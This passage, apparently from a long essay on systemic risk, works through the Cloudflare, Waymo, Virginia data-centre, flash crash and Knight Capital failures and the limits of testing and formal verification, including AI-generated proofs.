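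Maas recommended variety for this reason, but combining different models may add less protection than buyers expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes even when they are different models. The benefit of adding a second model from another company could therefore shrink as models improve.

Similar behaviour among AI systems is sometimes useful. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports experiments with coordination games, some of which reward players for making the same choice and others for making different ones. Language models coordinated powerfully, but the forces that made them do so could make a system fragile where it needs varied actions. Drivers on a narrow road benefit from all keeping to the same side, but if a motorway closes and every navigation program picks the same detour, the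 detour jams.

Variety is only a partial remedy, though. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine an electricity grid in which AI agents trade power. They describe how the agents could make prices unstable by all acting alike (herding), but also how differences between the agents could cause chaotic behaviour. They inferred both possibilities from earlier research and did not observe them on a real grid.

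### Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and screens out attacks. On 18 November 2025 a large part of its network failed, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. One of its products is a machine-learning model that estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot (an automated program). The model relies on a file listing the features it should examine. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

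At 11.05 UTC engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that built the file did not specify which set of tables to read, so after the change it also returned duplicates from a second set. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, and the program that handles web traffic crashed when it read the file. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but going from about 60 features to over 200 more than triples the list.) An older version of the program kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would also have blocked real visitors.

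An automated test detected the problem at 11.31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers, but staff were not confident of the cause until 13.37. The database upgrade was gradual, so at first the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down. Together with the fluctuations, this led staff to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again at 14.30, and everything was working by 17.06.

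Engineers upgrade systems gradually so that a bad change will do less damage. Here the precaution made the cause harder to recognise, which supports Maas's point about safeguards. But ordinary analysis could have found the fault. A test with an oversized file would have revealed the crash, and a reviewer might have noticed the careless query. Cloudflare's own remedies are conventional: checking the files it generates as strictly as customers' input, and adding more switches for turning features off.

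The model did not cause the outage, but its need for fresh data tightened the coupling, because a new file could reach the whole network within minutes. AI only partly explains this tighter coupling. A bot detector with hand-written rules would also need frequent updates, because bot operators would adapt just as fast.

### Waymo's queue

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they also sometimes ask for confirmation that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that a backlog built up. The delayed responses added to the congestion.

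A queue of this kind can grow suddenly. If remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and cars send 50, nobody waits long. If cars send 70, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a new request waits ten minutes behind 600 others. A waiting car may also block others. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, noted that some robotaxis in pictures from that day were blocking other robotaxis. It suggested that treating each car as independent would make such a jam harder to clear.

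The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's Chinmay Jain later told city supervisors that the cars had coped well at first, but that difficulty came as the blackout lasted into the evening. The requests also delayed answers on the hotline for police and firefighters, according to SFCTA, the city's transport agency. Emergency crews therefore had to wait longer for help with a stalled car.

The confirmation request closely resembles the screen that Bianchi and colleagues recommended for loosening coupling. It loosens coupling for a single car, which pauses until a person has looked. But the whole fleet relied on the same staff, so the safeguard also created a common-mode connection through which cars miles apart could delay one another.

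Waymo published its explanation three days later but did not say how long its staff took to recognise the backlog. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company gave neither the number of stalled cars nor a timeline at a state regulator's conference in January. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether staff were slow to diagnose the problem or understood it at once but could not keep up.

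Engineers could have predicted the backlog with little more than multiplication, using the size of the fleet, the number of traffic lights and how often cars ask for help. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment and that the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A diagram of the control structure, which Leveson's method requires, would have shown that every car relied on the same group of people for help.

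Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals don't need to send a request, as Jain explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same queue, but it also adds a shared connection through which a mistaken instruction would reach every car at once.

### The data centres that left the grid together

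In northern Virginia, AI was part of the load on the grid and played no part in controlling it. Companies have built so many data centres there, for AI and other computing, that their combined reaction to a small fault can disturb the grid across several states.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line against lightning failed. Grid equipment automatically disconnects a faulty line and soon tries to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each new attempt caused another dip in voltage. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

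Data centres have batteries to carry them through a dip, and many return to grid power as soon as it has passed. But some also count the dips, and typically switch to backup power after three in one minute. They then stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, from 60 data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics. The sudden fall in demand made frequency and voltage rise. Neither reached a dangerous level, but operators had to switch off equipment to bring the voltage down.

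Both settings were reasonable. Reconnecting a line quickly restores power after a temporary fault, and counting dips protects computers from a line that keeps failing. Anyone who had both settings could have found the conflict by subtraction, but each setting belonged to a different company. NERC had to ask the data centres' owners why the centres had disconnected, and published its explanation on 8 January 2025, six months after the event.

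A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. The figures below for this event come from *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), which gives preliminary findings from the grid operator PJM and the local utility, Dominion.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | A lightning arrester | A conductor that pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat |
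| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| How it left | Mostly at the third dip | In two waves, 67 seconds apart |
| Highest frequency (normally 60 Hz) | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | After hours, for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

The second event is the stronger example of tight coupling because one loss caused the next. The first wave took 2,970 megawatts of demand off the grid. This raised the voltage, which made data centres with a further 1,099 megawatts of demand disconnect. (The two waves add up to slightly more than the net fall that PJM measured.) The Iberian blackout spread in a similar way, except that power plants disconnected instead of data centres. Virginia's grid had enough in reserve to absorb the shock, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

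The line had faulted four times in 21 seconds shortly before the first wave, which fits the counting scheme that NERC had described. According to the preliminary findings, the event was probably due to how the data centres respond to changes in voltage, but the findings do not identify the counting scheme as the cause.

Engineers disagree about what needs to change. PJM quotes Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, as saying that the data centres are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon, replies in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that "no individual setting was wrong". He says that companies copied the same designs from site to site, so thousands of devices reacted in the same way, and that nobody had coordinated them with the grid. He has an interest in spreading the responsibility, but he also calls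 this the oldest kind of failure in his field, one that engineers learn to prevent. These devices don't use AI, but they have the same weakness as ten copies of a language model.

Such an event was foreseeable by July 2026. NERC had explained the first one eighteen months earlier, and another had followed in February 2025. PJM puts that second event at about 1,500 megawatts, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer as putting it at 1,800. Downer would not expect a true normal accident to recur like this. The recurrence fits better with Kroll and colleagues' view that organisations often know about a danger and fail to act. A federal regulator has ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for such sites by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the rules on how large a disturbance the sites must tolerate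 until 2027.

### Ordinary faults and AI as a diagnostician

No learned model caused any of these failures by making a decision that nobody could explain. Cloudflare's program crashed because of an ordinary software error, Waymo had too few people to answer requests from its cars, and the protective equipment in Virginia followed simple rules. These cases are good evidence that shared dependence and fast connections are dangerous, and that companies using AI are building more of both, but they offer almost no support for the argument from opacity. This may partly reflect which accidents produce clear reports. Cloudflare could explain its outage within a day because the cause was a file that engineers could open and read. A company whose neural network had misjudged something might have much less to publish.

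Maas accepts that much AI is loosely coupled. His example is software that advises courts on sentencing. It can be badly biased, but a human organisation has to act on each recommendation, which leaves time to notice a mistake or test the results for unfair patterns. He also expects fewer problems in fields such as healthcare and transport, where everyone involved gains from safe operation and has a reason to share lessons. Neither condition holds between opposing armed forces, so his exceptions do little to weaken Latiff's case.

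AI might also make complex systems easier to analyse. Maas suggested that researchers study whether it could recognise signs of a coming failure, but reported no results. The recent cases show where AI could help. Cloudflare's automated test detected a problem in three minutes, but people then needed two hours to find the cause. A program that compared the time the errors began with a list of recent changes might have pointed to the database within minutes. In Virginia, software could have compared the grid's settings with those of the data centres, if the companies had shared them. AI can also write proofs about conventional programs, which could remove some errors before anyone uses the software.

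Such help would be most trustworthy where the AI examines something unlike itself, such as a database or a power line. An AI that monitors other AI agents may overlook the errors they are most likely to make, because errors tend to be correlated across models.

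## How far testing and proof can reach

Any person or AI looking for faults in a system has to cope with the number of ways it can behave. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 sets of three. If each part is a switch that is either on or off, the system has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to check one by one. Even quite modest machines can therefore behave in more ways than people could examine individually.

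Engineers analyse systems by testing a sample of the possible states or by proving something that holds for all of them, instead of examining every state one by one.

### How many conditions a failure needs

A fault that appears only when 30 switches are in particular positions is almost impossible to find by trial and error, but one that depends on only two switches is easy to find. With 100 switches, ten well-chosen tests can try every pair in all four combinations of on and off, because each test tries one combination for each of the 4,950 pairs. The difficulty of testing real software therefore depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure.

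In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to combine to trigger software failures. Kuhn worked at NIST, the US standards institute, and the other two at NASA. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing scientific data, still under development, and compared the results with earlier studies of other software. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testers could have found 97 per cent of the flaws by trying all pairs of settings, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures. No failure in any of these systems needed more than six conditions.

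This means thorough testing needs far fewer tests. A device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, but only 48,450,000 combinations of four settings. Each test includes 4,845 of these, so about 20,000 tests could cover them all. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this kind of testing "effectively exhaustive", but warns that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

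These studies are good evidence that software with a vast number of states can still be testable. But they cover only failures that somebody noticed, reported and understood. The medical database held 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, and the 233 that lacked enough detail to count the conditions may include the harder cases. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software that depends on the order of events. Much of the software in cyber-physical systems is of this kind. The data centres in Virginia left the grid because three voltage dips came within a minute, a cause that a tester who varied the settings but not the timing would have missed.

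By Perrow's count, the Three Mile Island accident required four failures, which is within the range that Kuhn and colleagues found. But testers can cover thousands of combinations in one run of a program because they can safely change all its settings at once. Running a reactor with hundreds of valves in the wrong position would wreck the plant without showing which four had caused the damage.

A tester also has to recognise a wrong result. Automated tools detect crashes easily, but Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they usually miss logic bugs, in which a program breaks the implicit rules it should follow. Researchers at the company, which makes the Claude AI models, tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

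### How long a clean record has to be

Testers can also try to show that failures are rare, without finding their causes. Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *r*, testers need a run so long that a system failing at that rate would complete it only 5 per cent of the time:

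e^(−*rt*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours on average, testers need to run it for 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months. The usual target for faults that could destroy an airliner is less than one failure in a billion hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to show, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*, where *r* is the target failure rate per hour.

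Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of such software would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average.

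Butler and Finelli at NASA also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before. The other is to run versions of the program written by separate teams and choose each result by vote, but at such low failure rates nobody could test whether the versions fail independently.

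Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a different argument. If people know only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

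These results apply to systems that must be extremely reliable and that act continuously. A system that acts rarely, as an emergency shutdown system might, is easier to test because testers can give it inputs much faster than it would receive them in use. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, if a program normally receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, they could show that it meets the same requirement in 1.3 years of testing. Ashmore, of a British defence laboratory, similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

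### Self-driving cars and frequent updates

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the think tank RAND applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years.

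Waymo reported that its cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025. Even if nobody had died, that distance would show only that the death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, a limit more than twice the human rate. But crashes that cause serious injury are far more common than fatal ones, so evidence about them builds up sooner. Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer of these than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Fleet data can therefore provide evidence that testing before release could not, but only once the cars are on the road. The data are also less informative about events that affect every car at once, such as the backlog of requests in San Francisco, because even millions of ordinary trips include few chances to observe one.

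New software weakens the evidence again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as saying that the armed forces must get used to updates "in hours and days, not months and years". If 1,000 vehicles received a new version every day, each version would run for a total of 24,000 hours, which is only enough to show that it fails less than once in 8,000 hours. Engineers can also count the hours run by earlier versions, but then they need another reason to believe the update did no harm.

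Simulation can supply more hours of testing if it resembles real conditions. The same article describes a dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When DARPA put it in a real aircraft, the test pilots on board kept switching it off because of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, adds that nobody can test every combination of circumstances in which drones, ships and command systems might meet.

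### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or design meets a stated specification. As with the circuit that adds two numbers, one argument can cover every state. Suppose the 100 switches all start off, and the only control flips two at a time. The number of switches that are on will always be even, so it can never be exactly one.

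For some kinds of system, no general method can find such arguments. Engineers use hybrid automata, mathematical models that combine sudden changes with continuous ones, to describe cyber-physical systems. A simple thermostat, for example, has two modes, heating and off. The temperature rises smoothly during heating and falls smoothly when the heat is off, and the system changes mode at set temperatures. Engineers usually want to know whether the system can ever reach a dangerous state, such as a temperature that freezes the pipes. This is called the reachability problem.

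The reachability problem is easy for a thermostat, but in general it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it correctly for every hybrid automaton. This is because a hybrid automaton can imitate a computer. A continuous quantity, such as the level in a tank, can represent a whole number *n* as 1/2ⁿ. Halving the level adds one to the number, and doubling it subtracts one. Two such quantities, with modes that stand for the steps of a program, are enough to carry out any computation. An algorithm that solved every reachability problem could therefore determine whether any program will stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

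This worst-case result doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular thermostat or aircraft controller is safe. In *What's Decidable About Hybrid Automata?* (1995), Thomas Henzinger and three colleagues identified a class of hybrid automata for which an algorithm always gives an answer, and showed that slightly relaxing the restrictions on that class makes the problem undecidable. Designers can try to stay inside that class. The construction also depends on perfect precision, since it must distinguish a tank that stores the number 60 from one that stores 61. Sicun Gao and colleagues later showed that an algorithm can always answer if engineers ask about a fixed period and accept a small margin of error, although the calculation may take too long to be useful.

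### Neural networks

Questions about a neural network's output are usually decidable but can be very slow to answer. In a common design, each unit of the network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Each unit is in effect on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking a property of such a network is NP-complete. As with other NP-complete problems, every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

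They nevertheless verified several properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks had 300 units each. For example, they proved that if another aircraft was near and approaching from the left, within stated limits, a network would advise a strong right turn. By 2025 the best verification tools could check some properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters, but GPT-3 is thousands of times larger than those classifiers.

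The questions are narrow as well. Typically, a tool checks whether any tiny change in pixel brightness could make the network label one particular picture differently. Proving that no such change could affect the label on a photograph of one pedestrian doesn't show that the network will recognise the next pedestrian, and nobody knows how to define mathematically what all pedestrians look like. This is why runtime assurance puts a simple monitor around a network instead of verifying the network itself.

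### Proofs written by AI

Conventional programs are easier to verify, but until recently the work was extremely laborious. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its designers kept it small and simple partly so that they could prove that its code met its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes another early success, CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code. Both projects show that worst-case results do not stop people from proving a realistic program correct when they have designed it with proof in mind.

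Language models have greatly reduced the effort needed to write proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that this task suits the models unusually well because their mistakes do little harm. A proof checker, a small program that people have verified, rejects any invalid step, and the model tries again.

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced proofs it had produced with the company Theorem for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, in which a small test program passes a library huge numbers of random or altered inputs to try to make it crash. Claude turned these tests into statements about every input and then proved those statements.

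EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 test programs, no input smaller than 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or the failure of a built-in check. No amount of testing could have established this, because the number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits. The proofs took a few weeks to produce.

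The proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a design much less common in servers than Intel's x86. They cover each library only as the test programs use it. Claude had to repair some of the libraries first. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, says that the project found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

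The absence of crashes is also a limited property, since a library that always gave the wrong answer and then exited normally could satisfy it. The seL4 proof covers what the code does, so it would be misleading to compare its 20 person-years with Claude's few weeks. In at least one case Claude did prove more than the absence of crashes, according to OpenNET, by showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format.

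Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, verified a kernel more comparable to seL4. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes how they used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel, in 102 days, including the time spent building the proof framework. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proofs for it and a few programs running on it total about 1.6 million lines. They proved, for example, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages.

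This result bears on interactive complexity because the proof covers eight processor cores that run at once, share memory and receive interrupts. It also covers a disk that reads and writes memory by itself, and power that may fail at any moment. The proof holds for every possible order of these events. The developers of xv6 had not designed it for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to make a few changes and fix 11 bugs, some of which could crash the kernel. So people can sometimes prove things about an existing system with many interacting parts, although xv6 is tiny by industrial standards. The F-35 fighter has more than eight million lines of software, over a thousand times as many as xv6.

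Progress since then has been quick. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program of a common type on an x86 processor. The security company Zellic believes it is the first such proof to be published. However, all of these proofs concern conventional programs, whereas Claude is a neural network far too large for existing tools to verify.

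### What the proofs take for granted

A proof that a program meets its specification cannot reveal a mistake in the specification. A proof would not have saved the Mars Polar Lander, because the mistake was in its software's requirements. Tolmach and Klaus say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but others without that commercial interest agree.

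Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that someone has proved. He compares software to a car. An engine, like a database, has a job that engineers can define, but no formula describes a comfortable seat. The same difficulty arises in weapons. "Never fire at a friendly aircraft" is a clear rule for people, but a missile battery's software receives only radar tracks and identification signals. To prove that it follows the rule, engineers would have to specify which signals count as friendly, and the proof would not cover a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

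Errors can also lie in software or hardware outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a tester, with Claude's help, ran a program with a machine-checked proof 105 million times. The program's own code produced no memory errors, but the tester found two bugs outside what the proof covered, one of them in the runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the RISC-V model they were using as the definition of correct hardware. The model is widely used, so other people's proofs may have relied on the same mistake.

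For a network of systems, the most important gap in a proof may be in how the parts fit together. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the proofs for SP1, a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer). Its developers had proved statements about its components separately, but had assumed without proof that the mechanism joining those statements was correct. They disclosed this, and a later proof could fill the gap, but the assumption concerned the connections between parts, where Perrow and Latiff expect trouble.

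The physical world is harder to model than a processor. *How to Deal with the Complexity of Future Cyber-Physical Systems?* notes that physical parts have side effects, such as heat from friction, that can be as large as the intended effects. It adds that no comprehensive theory covers the combination of mechanical, electrical and software parts, so engineers rely on rules of thumb. Boeing's engineers assumed that cracks in the fuselage of the Aloha Airlines 737 would grow slowly, and even a valid proof based on that assumption would not have kept the roof from tearing off.

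### Reading the theorem instead of the proof

Nobody will read most of these proofs. OpenNET puts the proofs for the 123 libraries at about 180 million lines, and Keles puts them at a billion. Even at the lower figure, someone who read 50 lines a minute would need 30 years of full-time work. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a similar objection in the late 1970s. They argued that mathematicians trust a proof because others read it, discuss it and use it, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proofs that programs need. Gavran (2026) returns to their argument in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, now that AI writes the programs too, which leaves what he calls "a hole in our understanding" of them.

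The objection is weaker now that a computer can check every step. People need to understand what a machine has proved, but they don't need to follow the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a statement about printing that is easy to understand, though the proof is over a million lines long. They didn't inspect the proof, but they were heavily involved in deciding what to prove, and their instructions to the AI agents were about three times as long as their paper.

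Checking the statement can itself be slow. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs. Auditors had to compare every line with what the original paper meant, and Claude's first versions were so cluttered that the company spent most of its time making them readable. Small mistakes are easy to miss. If a definition of "safe distance" allowed negative values, a checker would accept a proof that two cars always keep a safe distance, even if they collided.

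AI can also find problems faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in six months the company's models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software, of which staff reviewed about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two more years, even if the models found nothing new. The limit here is people's time rather than their ability to understand any single flaw.

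Even a correct statement that people understand serves only some of the purposes of analysing a system. People can use it to rule out certain failures in advance, as long as its assumptions hold, but it doesn't explain how the system works. In 2026 Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days, and Anthropic said that such a proof should not replace an explanation that people can follow. Mathematicians can wait for that explanation, but if an assumption fails while a system is running, its operators may have only a few minutes to work out what is wrong with software that they did not write and whose proof they have never read.

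## Whether people can intervene in time

Operators don't always have to understand a failure to stop it. Someone who smells burning can turn off the electricity at the fuse box without knowing which appliance is at fault. This works if they notice in time, can reach the switch, and are safer with the power off. In well-documented cases from finance and air defence, people or safeguards had minutes or seconds to stop an automated system.

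### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 or 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast, with no news to explain it. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their findings that September, which are listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The account below follows the staff's summary, as reprinted on the investor's blog Can Turtles Fly in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

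Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and offers to buy had become scarce. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company's last sale of this many contracts, made partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

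High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon began selling too. The fund's program sold faster as trading volume rose, but much of that volume was the same contracts passing back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Because the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of trading volume, those trades alone would have added about 2,400 contracts to its target.

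By then the offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The price dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second, according to Senate testimony for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade (Duffy, 2010). At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51.

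The trouble in individual shares was only beginning. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check for false data or missed news. Many of these programs stopped at about the same time, and some firms left the market altogether. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of the shares. Orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade, and some shares sold for a penny or for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 p.m. levels.

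The exchange's pause stopped E-mini trading for everyone at the same time, so nobody lost out to a rival by waiting. When firms paused separately, they protected themselves but left fewer buyers in a market that was still open. A stop that was safe for one participant could endanger others, as with the two cars whose safety monitors covered only stationary obstacles.

### The dispute over the cause

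The regulators' staff blamed the large automated sale in an already strained market. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price ahead of slower traders.

In 2015 US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which makes it look as though many people want to sell. According to CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash. His program's orders had made up between 20 and 29 per cent of all offers to sell. A judge gave him a year of home detention instead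 of jail because he had helped the government identify other cheats, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the orders millisecond by millisecond in *The Flash Crash* and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. His orders were several steps away from the current price, and the researchers found that orders so far away had almost no effect on later prices. They agreed with the regulators' original explanation. By the CFTC's own timeline, Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2.40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall, which also makes a direct effect harder to believe.

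Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen emphasise that the connection between markets broke. Traders normally buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps its prices close together. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that this stopped working shortly before the crash, so sellers in one market could no longer reach buyers in another. Their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, describes its evidence as "suggestive", and Yueshen says the true cause is still not understood.

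Researchers also disagree about whether the pause caused the recovery. CME Group (2010) said it did, by letting traders enter and change orders. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a fund that follows the same index were increasingly delayed. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The researchers left open whether the labels, the pause or both had reassured traders. The price turned within seconds of the pause, which is good circumstantial evidence that the pause helped, but one crash is not enough to separate the two explanations.

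If the pause did work, it did so before anyone understood the crash. The exchange's software only had to detect that the price was about to move too far, and economists were still arguing about the cause years later. People can therefore limit some failures they cannot analyse. But nobody at the exchange could have reacted within the last half second, so the pause had to be triggered by a rule that people had chosen in advance. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

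### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in US-listed shares, had much more time to stop its failure in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the company installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once activated that code.

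On the morning of 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old code. The code should have stopped trading once it had filled each customer's order, but in 2005 programmers had moved the function that counted the shares, and nobody had retested the code. In 45 minutes the server turned 212 small orders into over 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

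Starting at about 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Engineers looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to run the old code as well.

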